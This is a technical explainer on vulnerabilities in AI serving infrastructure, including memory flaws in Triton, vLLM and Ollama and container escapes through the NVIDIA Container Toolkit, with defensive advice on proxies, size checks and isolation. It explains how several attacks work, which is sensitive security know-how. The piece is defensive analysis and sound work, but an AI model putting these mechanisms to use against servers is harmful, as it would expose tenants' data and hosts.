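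An allowlist works better than a blocklist because the proxy will then block any control endpoint added in a new vLLM release, even if administrators don't know about it. The proxy can also authenticate callers and limit how many requests each may send. Administrators can reach the control endpoints by another route, for example from one internal machine with its own credentials.

This only works if customers cannot bypass the proxy, so the firewall must refuse direct connections to the inference server, including its gRPC port. An attacker could still use a malicious image URL to make the server send a request to its own control endpoints, which would not pass through the proxy. The image loader's plain requests may not be enough to trigger most commands, but the operator still needs the address checks.

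Restricting access to a list of permitted endpoints also doesn't block a chat request that contains a dangerous image URL, because the request goes to a permitted endpoint. To block it, the proxy would have to inspect the message and remove or rewrite the URL, as Sysdig suggests for operators who cannot update LMDeploy.

The proxy would have stopped ordinary users from reaching LiteLLM's tool-testing and settings endpoints, which only administrators need. It would have protected the key-creation endpoint less, because ordinary users need that endpoint and the proxy would have passed on their requests. LiteLLM itself had to check which permissions the user was asking for.

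Check Point advises companies to confirm that users with limited roles cannot do more than those roles allow. An operator can check this by using an ordinary customer's key from outside the network to try each administrative function on a test copy of the service. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, since new releases can add endpoints or change the checks on old ones.

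## Triton, vLLM and Ollama: malformed inputs that expose or corrupt memory

An attacker can take over an inference server by sending a request with a false size or position in its data, even if the request uses a valid key and a permitted endpoint. Tensors, images and model files contain descriptions of their own layout, and a program that relies on a false description may read or write memory unrelated to the request. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in Triton, vLLM and Ollama since 2025. Replacing pickle with a safer format does not prevent them, because the harmful part of the message can be a plain number.

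### How a false size leads outside a program's memory

A program stores data in blocks of memory that it reserves, usually in a region called the heap. Suppose a server reserves 400 bytes for a list of 100 four-byte numbers. To find the number at position 7, it goes 7 × 4 = 28 bytes past the start of the block. If a request specifies position 5,000, the same calculation gives an address 20,000 bytes past the start, far beyond the end of the block. A negative position gives an address before the start.

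The memory just outside a buffer usually belongs to another part of the same program. An out-of-bounds read can return another customer's prompt or an access key. An out-of-bounds write replaces data the program needs, which often just crashes the server. But memory also contains pointers, which are stored addresses of other data or of the next function the program should run. An attacker who overwrites the right pointer may be able to run their own code.

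Python checks positions in its lists and stops with an error if a position does not exist. Python is too slow for a language model's arithmetic or for decoding video, so Python servers leave that work to libraries written in compiled languages such as C and C++, which generally don't check positions unless the programmer adds a check. Programmers often leave these checks out to save time. A server written almost entirely in Python can therefore have a memory flaw in a library that its developers did not write.

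### Triton: a private name in an error message

Triton runs models built with many machine-learning frameworks. It passes each request to a backend, a component that runs one kind of model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in the Python backend. Several other backends partly rely on this one, so operators may be running it even if they serve no Python models.

The backend has a C++ part that receives requests and a separate process that loads and runs the model. To exchange data quickly, they use shared memory, a block that several processes can open if they know its name. The block contains internal control data as well as tensors. Triton gives the block a long, random name, and the block's security depends on keeping that name private.

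Triton also has a public shared-memory feature. A program on the same machine can create its own shared-memory block and give Triton the block's name. Triton then reads inputs from the block and writes outputs to it, which avoids sending large tensors over the network.

Wiz found that an outsider could use the public feature to reach the private block. A very large request made the backend run out of space, and Triton returned an error message containing the block's full name. Triton then accepted that name through the public interface without checking whether the block belonged to the user. This let the attacker read and alter the backend's internal data with normal inference requests. That data included pointers, and changing them could make the backend access memory outside the block.

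| Failure | What Triton did | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Returned the name of an internal block in an error | An error message without internal details |
| Ownership | Let a user register a block that belonged to the backend | A check that the block is the user's own |
| Bounds | Followed altered pointers out of the block | A check that each address lies inside the block |

NVIDIA's three identifiers do not match these failures exactly. CVE-2025-23320 covers the disclosure and scores 7.5, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025). CVE-2025-23319 covers an out-of-bounds write and scores 8.1 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025). CVE-2025-23334 covers an out-of-bounds read and scores 5.9 in *CVE-2025-23334* from NKI, Hungary's national cybersecurity institute. The missing ownership check has no identifier of its own, although the leaked name would have been of little use if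 the check had been in place.

CVSS rates each flaw separately, and none of the three scores is critical, although together the flaws could give an outsider control of the server. An operator who prioritised only critical flaws might have left the whole chain unpatched.

Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA announced the fixed version, 25.07, on 4 August. Wiz shows how an attacker could read and change the backend's memory, but it only outlines how that could lead to running code and has withheld the final steps of the attack.

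A Triton developer, yinggeh (2025), merged a bounds check for shared memory on 7 July but wrote no automated test for it, reasoning that a separate change to the server made the attack impossible. That decision was questionable because, if a later release weakened the server's protection, the project would need the bounds check and have no test to show whether it still worked.

The ownership problem also seems to have persisted after the August release. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23329* describes a flaw in all Triton versions before 25.08 that lets an attacker identify, access and corrupt the Python backend's shared memory. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 16 September classes this as an access control failure and lists denial of service as the only consequence. Neither explains how the attacker would identify the memory, so the route may have differed from the one Wiz described. For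 operators, the sensible minimum version is therefore 25.08, not 25.07.

Remote customers have no use for Triton's shared-memory feature, because they cannot create a memory block on Triton's machine. A proxy that permits only the endpoints customers need would therefore have blocked the registration step, even before anyone knew about the flaw. A hostile program running on the same machine could still bypass the proxy.

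### vLLM: sparse tensors with impossible positions

vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, the numbers into which a model would otherwise convert a text prompt. A client sends them as a saved PyTorch tensor. vLLM's developers had taken precautions against pickle here, by using a loading option that accepts tensors and other plain data but not arbitrary functions. They had not checked whether the tensor's own description of its contents was valid.

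A dense tensor stores every number, including the zeros, while a sparse tensor stores its overall shape and a list of the non-zero numbers with their positions. For a 1,000-by-1,000 grid with only three non-zero numbers, the dense form stores a million numbers, while the sparse form stores only three values and their positions, along with the shape.

To make a sparse tensor dense, PyTorch reserves memory for the full grid and writes each listed number into its place. In a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, counting from zero, a number at row 2, column 5 goes to place 2 × 1,000 + 5 = 2,005. A number at row 5,000, column 0 would go to place 5,000,000, but the grid has only a million places. At four bytes per number, it would land 16 million bytes past the end of the reserved memory. Because the attacker chooses both the position and the value, such a write is easier to aim than an accidental overflow.

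PyTorch can check the positions, but the check is off by default and vLLM had not turned it on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-62164, which has a severity score of 8.8. Researchers at AXION found it in vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. Any customer with access to the completions endpoint could crash the server and might be able to run code on it.

vLLM's developers first responded in version 0.11.1 by switching prompt embeddings off by default. This protected the many operators who did not use the feature. Anyone who switched it back on was as exposed as before. In January 2026 the developers acknowledged that the fix was insufficient, and version 0.13.0 began checking that positions were neither negative nor beyond the declared shape. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), which records that second repair, explains that PyTorch leaves the check off for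 performance reasons.

The remaining flaw received a CVE number only on 20 June, more than five months after the developers announced it. CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-56340, lists every version from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0 as affected. In that time, a scanner that relied on CVE numbers could have missed the flaw in version 0.12.0 on a server with prompt embeddings switched on.

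Version numbers alone are not enough for packaged software either. In July, Red Hat's part of the same record listed its vLLM containers for NVIDIA GPUs as unaffected, but some older containers for other chips, including Google's TPUs, as affected. Red Hat advised operators to turn the feature off if they did not need it and to restrict who could submit embeddings.

VulnCheck and NVD also disagreed about the likely harm. VulnCheck, which issued the CVE number, scored the flaw at 8.8 because corrupted memory might expose data or let an attacker run code. NVD counted only the loss of service, and its vector gives a score of 7.5. The lower score fits the harm that is easiest to cause, but an operator with several customers on one server has good reason to plan for the higher one, because an attacker who ran code there could probably read every customer's prompts.

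Version 0.13.0 did not end the problem. PyTorch's check is turned on or off for the whole process, so changing the setting affects every tensor being loaded. vLLM recorded the setting, turned the check on, loaded a tensor and then restored the original setting. But one chat request can contain several embeddings, which vLLM loads at the same time. If one load finished and turned the check off while another was still running, vLLM could convert the other tensor unchecked.

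This flaw, CVE-2026-73557, affects versions from 0.20.2rc0, a test release, up to but not including 0.26.0, again only with prompt embeddings switched on. The CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026) entry gives it a score of 6.3 and lists only a limited loss of service as its impact. Developers can avoid the mistake by checking each tensor's positions directly, without relying on a setting that other requests can change.

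### Small requests that expand into gigabytes

A sparse tensor can also do harm when every position in it is valid. Suppose a client sends one non-zero number and declares a grid of 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns:

- The grid has 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion places.
- At four bytes each, the dense form needs 160 billion bytes, or 160 GB.

The request might be only a few hundred bytes, so a limit on request size would not stop it. The position check would not stop it either, since the one number lies inside the grid. The server would try to reserve 160 GB and, on most machines, either fail or leave no memory for other users' requests.

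vLLM now calculates the dense size from the declared shape before it converts the tensor. The default limit is 2 GiB, or about 2.15 billion bytes, so vLLM would reject this tensor without reserving any memory for it. The largest square grid of four-byte numbers that passes has 23,170 rows and columns. The limit applies to each embedding separately, however. Forty simultaneous requests just under it could still need nearly 80 GiB, so operators also have to limit how many such requests the server handles at once.

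Compressed media can expand in a similar way. A picture of a single colour compresses to a very small file, but the decoder has to produce every pixel. vLLM rejects pictures larger than about 179 million pixels before it reserves memory for them. It also stops downloading a file once the download exceeds 256 MB.

vLLM limits both the duration and the decoded size of audio because a false sample rate in a file's header can make a recording appear shorter than it is. Programs usually calculate duration by dividing the number of samples (individual measurements of sound) by the sample rate in the header. A recording of 480 million samples at a true rate of 48,000 per second lasts 10,000 seconds, almost three hours. If the header gives a rate of 960,000 per second, the recording appears to last only 500 seconds and passes vLLM's ten-minute limit. At four bytes per sample, it would still take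 up 1.92 GB when decoded, so it would exceed vLLM's separate 256 MiB limit on decoded audio, which doesn't depend on the header.

Developers have to add such limits to each format separately, and they have missed some. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) reports that vLLM accepted video as a series of JPEG images in one request without limiting the number of images, so a single request could exhaust the server's memory.

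A tensor of reasonable size can also have the wrong shape for the model. Models require embeddings of a particular width, but vLLM checked only the number of dimensions, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019*. It would accept a two-dimensional embedding with 500 columns when the model needed 4,096. The mismatch crashed the engine, and every other customer's request failed with it. This could happen even with models that did not support image embeddings.

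Operators can lower most of these limits to suit their service. For example, a service that handles staff photographs of receipts doesn't need to accept 179-megapixel images. In vLLM's settings, however, a value of zero removes the limit. Some ordinary request settings should be limited too. By default, a client can ask vLLM for up to 16,384 alternative answers to one prompt, but vLLM's developers suggest a maximum of 64 or 128 for a public service.

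### CVE-2026-22778: a memory address in an error message

An attacker who can overwrite memory usually needs to know the addresses of the code or data they are targeting. Operating systems make this difficult with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses each time it starts. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, so an attacker who needs millions of guesses will crash the server many times and attract attention.

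vLLM uses PIL, a Python image library, to open pictures. When PIL could not read a picture, its error message described the object that held the picture's data, and Python's standard description of such an object includes its memory address. vLLM passed the whole message back to the client. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* states that the leaked address reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. At one guess per second, that is the difference between more than a century and eight seconds.

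The leak became dangerous when combined with a flaw in FFmpeg, a set of media decoders included in OpenCV, which vLLM used to decode video. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000 pictures could write past the end of its memory block. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker could use both flaws to run commands on a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. Only servers that offered a video model were vulnerable. vLLM requires no API key by default, and even on servers that required one, the attack worked through the unprotected `/invocations` endpoint. The chain has a severity score of 9.8 and affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

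Version 0.14.1 fixed both parts. Miggo, which sells application security software, reports in *CVE-2026-22778* that the release updated to an OpenCV package with a corrected FFmpeg and added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages.

The new function worked, but some of vLLM's code did not use it. The developers had added it in four places that handled errors for the OpenAI-style interface. Other code, including an interface that copies Anthropic's request format, still returned the original messages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reports that five lines with this fault were still in vLLM's main source code on 26 May, and lists all versions up to 0.23.0 as affected. In July the advisory still listed no fixed version, although it linked to a code change.

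By then the corrected FFmpeg had removed the overflow, so the leaked address was no longer enough to take over a server. An attacker could use it again if someone found another way to corrupt vLLM's memory, which seems fairly likely given the repeated fixes to vLLM's handling of sparse tensors.

A filter that removes memory addresses from error messages has to recognise every form an address can take, and every error has to pass through it. It would not have caught Triton's leak, which was a name. Discarding the library's message and returning a fixed one, such as "The image could not be read", with a reference number is safer. The server can keep the full error in a private log, where staff can look it up by the number a customer quotes. Fixed messages give customers less help with their own mistakes, but they also give less help to attackers, some of whom used Ray's error messages to correct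 their jobs.

An operator can also do this in the proxy by replacing the text of all server errors before they reach customers. This also covers new endpoints, so the operator doesn't have to wait for vLLM's developers to find each one.

### Ollama: other people's conversations in a model file

The flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, involved a model file rather than a request to a model. Ollama lets users upload models in GGUF, a common format for language-model weights. A GGUF file lists each tensor's shape and where its numbers begin in the file. Ollama can also quantise an uploaded model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory.

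Ollama did not check whether a model file was long enough to contain the tensors it listed. Suppose an attacker uploads a file that declares a 100 MB tensor but contains only 1 MB of numbers. During quantisation, Ollama reads the 1 MB and continues through the next 99 MB of its own memory as if it were part of the model, then writes the results into the new model file. The attacker then uses Ollama's normal model-sharing feature to publish the new model to a server they control, and receives whatever the memory contained.

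The leaked memory could include other people's conversations. Ollama holds each chat message in memory while it prepares an answer, and the text may remain there afterwards. If a bank's staff share one Ollama server, a lawyer's question about a confidential contract could end up stored as "weights" in the attacker's model. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) also lists API keys, environment variables and system prompts, which are the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. The attacker cannot choose which memory follows the uploaded numbers, but could repeat the attack and collect different data each time.

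Ollama is written in Go, which normally checks that an index falls within an array, as Python does. The Hacker News reports that the function at fault used Go's "unsafe" package, which lets programmers bypass those checks. Go's memory safety therefore did not protect Ollama in this function, which handled untrusted files.

The fix in version 0.17.1 checks sizes in two places. Before reading a tensor, Ollama adds its declared starting point to its declared size and rejects the file if the total exceeds the file's real length. The quantiser then checks the length of the data again before the unsafe read. In the example above, the first check would reject the file because 100 MB exceeds 1 MB.

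Ollama's endpoints for creating and publishing models require no login, so anyone who can connect to an unpatched server can carry out the attack. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the data security company that found the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. This is plausible, since Hou and colleagues had found roughly half that number a year earlier. The estimate covers all exposed servers, some of which may already have been patched.

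Ollama accepts only local connections by default, according to the CVE record and Hammouchi and Lenzini, although Cyera says it accepts connections from every network. An operator deciding which machines to check first can therefore treat a laptop with the original settings as much less urgent than a shared server that somebody opened to colleagues.

The fix became public on 25 February 2026, but the flaw had no CVE until 4 May. Operators who update only when a scanner reports a problem stayed exposed for almost ten weeks, while anyone could work out the flaw from the corrected code. Cyera advises operators whose servers were reachable from the internet to assume the keys in memory may have leaked and to replace them.

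A proxy that requires a login for creating and publishing models would have blocked outsiders. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown servers would have stopped the attacker from using the publishing feature to collect the stolen data. Neither measure fixes the over-read, so a colleague with permission to create models could still have copied other people's conversations into a model.

### Have attackers used these flaws?

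None of the records describes a real attack using any of these flaws. In August 2025, Particle.news' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python-Backend Flaws* reported no evidence that the Triton chain had been exploited. OSV's record of CVE-2025-62164, the original sparse-tensor flaw, mentions no attacks. CISA noted in the CVE records for the other flaws that it knew of no exploitation, but it added those notes very soon after publication.

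| Flaw | CVE published | CISA's note of no known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 2 February 2026 | 3 February 2026 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | 4 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-56340 | 20 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-73557 | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 |

The note in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) is typical in that it reflects a single day of experience. It contains little information about the following months.

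These attacks are also hard to recognise. Operators may mistake a crash caused by a malformed tensor for an ordinary bug. The theft from Ollama looks like a user creating and sharing a model, and it leaves the original conversations in place. To detect it, operators could search the logs for models that no staff member remembers creating and for uploads to unfamiliar servers.

The vLLM flaws are probably less attractive to criminals than an open Ray cluster. Prompt embeddings are off by default, and the video attack requires a server with a video model. Using memory corruption to run code also takes more skill than submitting a job to Ray. The Ollama flaw can be exploited without that skill, so it is the most urgent of these to fix on any server that other people can reach.

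### Running decoders in restricted processes

Size checks prevent only the mistakes a developer has thought of, and vLLM's developers could not reasonably have found every flaw in FFmpeg. Once someone reported a flaw, they had to wait for a corrected version. They could limit the damage beforehand by decoding images and video in a separate process with no credentials, no network connection and a fixed memory limit.

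The main server would pass the file to this decoder process and receive the decoded pixels. If an attacker used a malicious video to take over the decoder, their code could read that customer's video but no keys or other customers' prompts. If a small file expanded beyond the decoder's memory limit, the operating system would stop the decoder, and the server could return an error and keep running. Each customer needs a separate decoder process, or a new one for each file, so that no data from one customer is left for the next.

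The same arrangement would have helped Ollama. If Ollama had quantised each uploaded model in a new process, the over-read would have exposed only that process's memory, which would have contained no conversations. The developers would also have had to clear the environment variables, since a new process normally inherits them from the program that starts it.

Running a model in a separate process can fail to contain an attack. Triton kept the model apart from the C++ process that received requests, but the two shared a block of memory, and the C++ process followed pointers it found there. A server has to check a decoder's output as carefully as a customer's request. For an image 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, with three bytes per pixel, it should accept only an output of 2,400,000 bytes.

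Separate processes take time to start, and copying decoded video between them uses memory and processor time. For small pictures, the delay would probably be slight compared with the model's response time. GPU work is harder to confine because the restricted process must be able to call the GPU driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel.

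## NVIDIA Container Toolkit: escape from a customer's container to the host

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host connects it to the GPU driver. On NVIDIA hardware this software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of open-source tools that runs with administrator (root) privileges on the host. Researchers have found several ways for a container image (the files and settings from which a container starts) to exploit the toolkit and take control of the host. If a cloud company runs its customers' images, one customer could therefore take control of a machine that other customers also use.

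### How a container gets a GPU

A container with a GPU typically starts in four steps:

1. Docker, a common program for running containers, combines the settings in the customer's image with the operator's own into a specification for the new container.
2. The toolkit adds hooks to the specification. These are small programs that run at set points while the container starts.
3. A lower-level program called runc begins to build the container and runs the hooks, which make the GPU and the host's driver libraries available inside it.
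4. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the customer's program.

Wiz explains that step 3 is the dangerous step because the hooks run from the host and handle files the customer supplied, before some of the container's restrictions apply. Limits on what the customer's program may do don't help, because the program hasn't started yet. On Kubernetes, NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs the toolkit automatically, so some cluster operators may be running it without having chosen it.

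Three of the toolkit's flaws involved the forward compatibility feature of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. An image built with a recent version of CUDA can include extra libraries that let it run on a host with an older driver, which helps when operators cannot update drivers on busy machines. To support this, the toolkit had to inspect the customer's image and act on what it found.

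### CVE-2024-0132 and its incomplete repair

The first of the three, CVE-2024-0132, was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. The toolkit listed the compatibility libraries in the image and checked that every path stayed inside the container. It then mounted the libraries one by one, making each appear at a second location. An attacker could arrange the image so that one mount changed what a later path pointed to. The toolkit did not check the paths again, so it could mount the host's entire file system inside the container.

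The container had read-only access to the host's files, which was enough to expose other customers' data. Wiz's researchers also gained full control of the host, because read-only access did not stop them from sending commands to Docker through a socket among those files.

The address check suggested for LMDeploy had a similar weakness and can be fixed in a similar way. To avoid the problem here, a program can open the file once, check the opened file, and mount it without looking up the path again.

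Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch, version 1.16.2, on 26 September. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, that version skipped directories and symbolic links (files that point to another location) when it mounted libraries. Trend Micro studied the patch in October and found that a crafted container could still reach the host's files (*Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*). NVIDIA's security team also identified the problem, which became CVE-2025-23359.

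By default, version 1.17.4 no longer mounts compatibility libraries from the image. It was available by mid-February 2025, so an operator who upgraded promptly in September 2024 could have remained exposed for more than four months while believing the flaw was fixed. According to Trend Micro, operators who re-enable the old behaviour in 1.17.4 are still vulnerable.

### CVE-2025-23266: a trusted program with the customer's settings

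NVIDIA restored forward compatibility in version 1.17.5 through a new hook because some users needed it. In May 2025, two Wiz researchers exploited the toolkit again at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks, and won $30,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). Wiz named the flaw NVIDIAScape.

The attack relied on environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. An image can include its own, for example to tell a training script where to find its data. They are meant for the customer's program, but the toolkit's hook also received them. kidbomb's *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)* traces this to a combination of ordinary behaviours. Docker copied the image's variables into the specification. The toolkit then added a hook without specifying any variables for it, and such a hook inherits them from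 the process that starts it.

Some Linux environment variables control which code a program loads before it runs its own instructions. A customer could use one to make the hook load code from the image, which then ran with the hook's privileges on the host. A check inside the hook would have come too late, as does inspecting an object after unpickling it, because the code has already run by then.

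MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0, with a vector that requires only an ordinary account. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, hosts are at risk whether or not they are reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. A developer's workstation with no public address is vulnerable if the developer runs a malicious image. Wiz therefore advises operators to start by updating hosts that run public or untrusted images.

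The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. In versions before 1.17.5, it affects only containers that use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer standard for describing the devices a container needs. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw by giving each hook its own list of environment variables, so that it no longer inherits any. The list holds a single debugging variable, set to "false". In its notes for 1.17.8, NVIDIA mentions only that variable and calls the version a bugfix release, so an operator who relied on the notes would have seen no reason to update urgently. NVIDIA published a separate security bulletin on 15 July 2025. Operators who could not update could turn off the forward-compatibility hook and do without that feature.

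Sources differ on which versions of the GPU Operator are affected. NVIDIA's CVE entry lists versions up to 25.3.0, Wiz includes 25.3.1, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives 25.3.2 as the first fixed version. The difference no longer matters much, because fixing a later flaw requires a newer version.

### How many cloud environments were affected?

Wiz estimated that NVIDIAScape affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. Its earlier estimate for CVE-2024-0132 was over 35%. Neither report describes the sample or the method. The estimates may come from the cloud accounts that Wiz scans for its customers, who may not be typical.

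Attackers also can't always exploit a vulnerable copy of the toolkit. Upwind, another cloud security company, points out that NVIDIAScape requires several conditions and considers most AI workloads safe. One condition involves the forward-compatibility mode. When kidbomb reproduced the attack on version 1.17.7, they had to change the toolkit's settings before the hook would run. According to NVIDIA's notes, that version used a different mode by default. If a company runs only images built by its own staff, an attacker would also need to get a malicious image accepted first.

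The 37% is therefore best understood as a rough share of environments that needed an update. The danger was concentrated in services that run untrusted container images. Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable on several cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could have used it to take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants.

### Later flaws and the evidence of attacks

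The toolkit has had other flaws of this kind. Version 1.17.0 fixed CVE-2024-0134, in which links created during start-up could lead out of the container. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23267* (2025) describes a flaw published alongside NVIDIAScape, in which an attacker could use a crafted image to misdirect a different hook and tamper with data or cause a denial of service.

In version 1.18.0, NVIDIA made CDI the default method for connecting GPUs and deprecated the older one, a sensible change because CVE-2024-0132 had not affected containers that used CDI. But CDI also uses hooks, and the toolkit still prepares containers from untrusted files. On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* advises installing a GPU Operator version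 newer than 26.3.1. Customers of packaged systems had to wait longer for a fix, and Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its corrected package to 20 July.

| Flaw | Cause | CVSS score | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A path changed after the toolkit had checked it | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The first repair left a way to do the same | 8.3 | 1.17.4, with default settings |
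| CVE-2025-23266 | A hook inherited settings from the image | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Something changed between a check and its use | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that an IBM researcher broke the toolkit with a single bug at the May 2026 contest and won $50,000, while another team ran out of time. The bug may have been CVE-2026-24260, which NVIDIA disclosed seven weeks later, but Childs doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

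There is no public evidence that criminals have used any of the four flaws in the table. CISA's note on NVIDIAScape records no exploitation, but CISA wrote it within a day of the CVE's publication. OffSeq's November 2026 tracker page, *CVE-2026-24260*, is more informative because it covers more than four months without a reported attack. Attacks on cloud hosts could still go unreported, since often only the provider can notice them and it may prefer not to announce them.

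Criminals do use container escapes in general. CISA warned in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel, according to *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese news site iThome.

### Are containers enough on their own?

Wiz argues that a service with several tenants should "assume a vulnerability" in its containers and add at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. The toolkit's record supports this. NVIDIA competently fixed the reported flaws, but in less than two years researchers still found four ways for an image to attack the host.

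Other container software has similar problems. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runc, two of which let an attacker redirect a mount much as in CVE-2024-0132. runc in turn relies on the Linux kernel, which containers share with the host. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities were published in 2026 by the autumn. AI systems are adding to that number. One built by the security company XBOW found a serious kernel flaw that human reviewers had largely overlooked, and did most of the work of showing that it could give an attacker root access.

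The total exaggerates the danger to a well-configured host, because a restricted container cannot reach much of the kernel. XBOW's flaw, for example, requires a network-administration permission that an ordinary training job does not need. But operators cannot easily tell which of several thousand flaws their tenants can reach, and Linux distributions are slow to release fixes.

Virtual machines can also fail to isolate tenants. In November 2026, Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reported a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, on hosts with AMD processors. A tenant inside a virtual machine could read and change the host's memory, including that of other virtual machines. Linux distributions had no corrected kernels ready, so Root.cz advised operators to disable nested virtualisation, the ability to run one virtual machine inside another.

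Wiz's advice still holds despite this objection, because an attacker who escapes from a container must then break the hypervisor, which exposes far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel. But operators who rely on virtual machines have to keep the hypervisor updated as carefully as the toolkit.

### gVisor, lightweight virtual machines and dedicated servers

Google's gVisor, a substitute kernel of the kind AWS recommends, runs in user space and handles most of a container's requests itself, which makes many flaws in the host's kernel harder to reach. For GPU work, it still has to forward requests to the NVIDIA driver on the host.

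gVisor also depends on the same toolkit. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 let an attacker mount the host's files inside a container protected by gVisor, though the next step, taking over the host through Docker, needed adjustment on some Linux distributions. The toolkit itself brought the files into the container, so the attacker did not have to break through gVisor. Wiz does not report testing NVIDIAScape on gVisor, but gVisor probably would not have contained that attack either, because the flawed hook is part of the host's set-up work.

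Kata Containers runs each container, or a small group of them, in its own lightweight virtual machine. The operator can assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine and run the driver and the toolkit inside it. Each of the four flaws would then give an attacker control of that virtual machine but not of the host. This protection is lost if the operator leaves the toolkit's hooks running on the host. Amazon designed Firecracker to start very small virtual machines quickly, with few virtual devices and no GPU support, so an operator should first confirm that a GPU can be attached.

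Isolation also depends on where the driver runs. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver, 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Tenants in ordinary containers or gVisor all use the host's copy of the driver. A virtual machine with its own GPUs has its own copy, so most driver flaws would endanger only the tenant who exploited them, although some of the 98 were in firmware, which runs on the GPU itself. NVIDIA also disclosed a critical flaw in vGPU, its software for dividing a GPU among virtual machines, which isn't needed when each machine has whole GPUs to itself.

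If the operator gives each tenant a dedicated server, a container escape still succeeds, but the attacker finds no other tenant on the host.

| | Ordinary containers | gVisor | Lightweight virtual machines with whole GPUs | Dedicated servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What tenants share | Kernel, GPU driver and toolkit | GPU driver, toolkit and, less directly, the kernel | Hypervisor and physical machine | Network and control plane |
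| How a tenant reaches a GPU | Through the host's driver | gVisor forwards requests to the host's driver | Through a driver in the virtual machine | Through the server's own driver |
| CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 | Attacker reaches the host | Attacker reaches the host's files (Wiz tested the first flaw) | Attacker reaches only the virtual machine | Attacker reaches only that tenant's server |
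| CVE-2025-23266 | Attacker reaches the host | Attacker probably reaches the host | Attacker reaches only the virtual machine | Attacker reaches only that tenant's server |
| Main cost | Little beyond the container itself | Slower requests to the operating system | Memory, start-up time and administration | Idle GPUs |

Wiz recommends virtual machines without measuring how much they slow jobs down, which depends heavily on the workload. An extra minute of startup time would hardly affect a training job that runs for a week, but it could make a service unusable if it starts a new container for every request. gVisor should slow a job that reads millions of small files more than one that spends nearly all its time computing on the GPU. Operators have to time their own jobs under each design, using the same GPUs and data.

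### Two customers on an eight-GPU server

Suppose a bank and a clinic share a server with eight GPUs and use four each. The server runs a version of the toolkit that is vulnerable to NVIDIAScape, with the flawed hook enabled. Someone at the bank downloads a malicious container image from a public site and runs it.

With ordinary containers, the attacker gains root access to the host. They can read the clinic's patient records in files and memory, copy its model and use all eight GPUs. They can also take the host's credentials, which may give them access to the rest of the cluster.

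gVisor probably would not have changed the result, because the hook runs on the host. It would have given the clinic much better protection if the attacker had relied on an ordinary kernel flaw.

If each customer has a lightweight virtual machine with the toolkit inside it, the attacker gains control of the bank's virtual machine and its four GPUs. The hypervisor still isolates the clinic's records, and the attacker would need something like the AMD flaw to reach them.

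With dedicated servers, the attacker takes over the bank's whole machine, but the clinic's work runs on another. The clinic could still be at risk if the bank's server holds credentials that work across the cluster.

With the second server, the operator has 16 GPUs for two customers who need eight between them. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the eight idle ones cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. If each customer needed eight GPUs, separate servers would leave none idle. An operator could reasonably give dedicated servers to customers who can fill them and put smaller customers in virtual machines. Under either design, the operator must still clear a GPU's memory before giving it to another customer.

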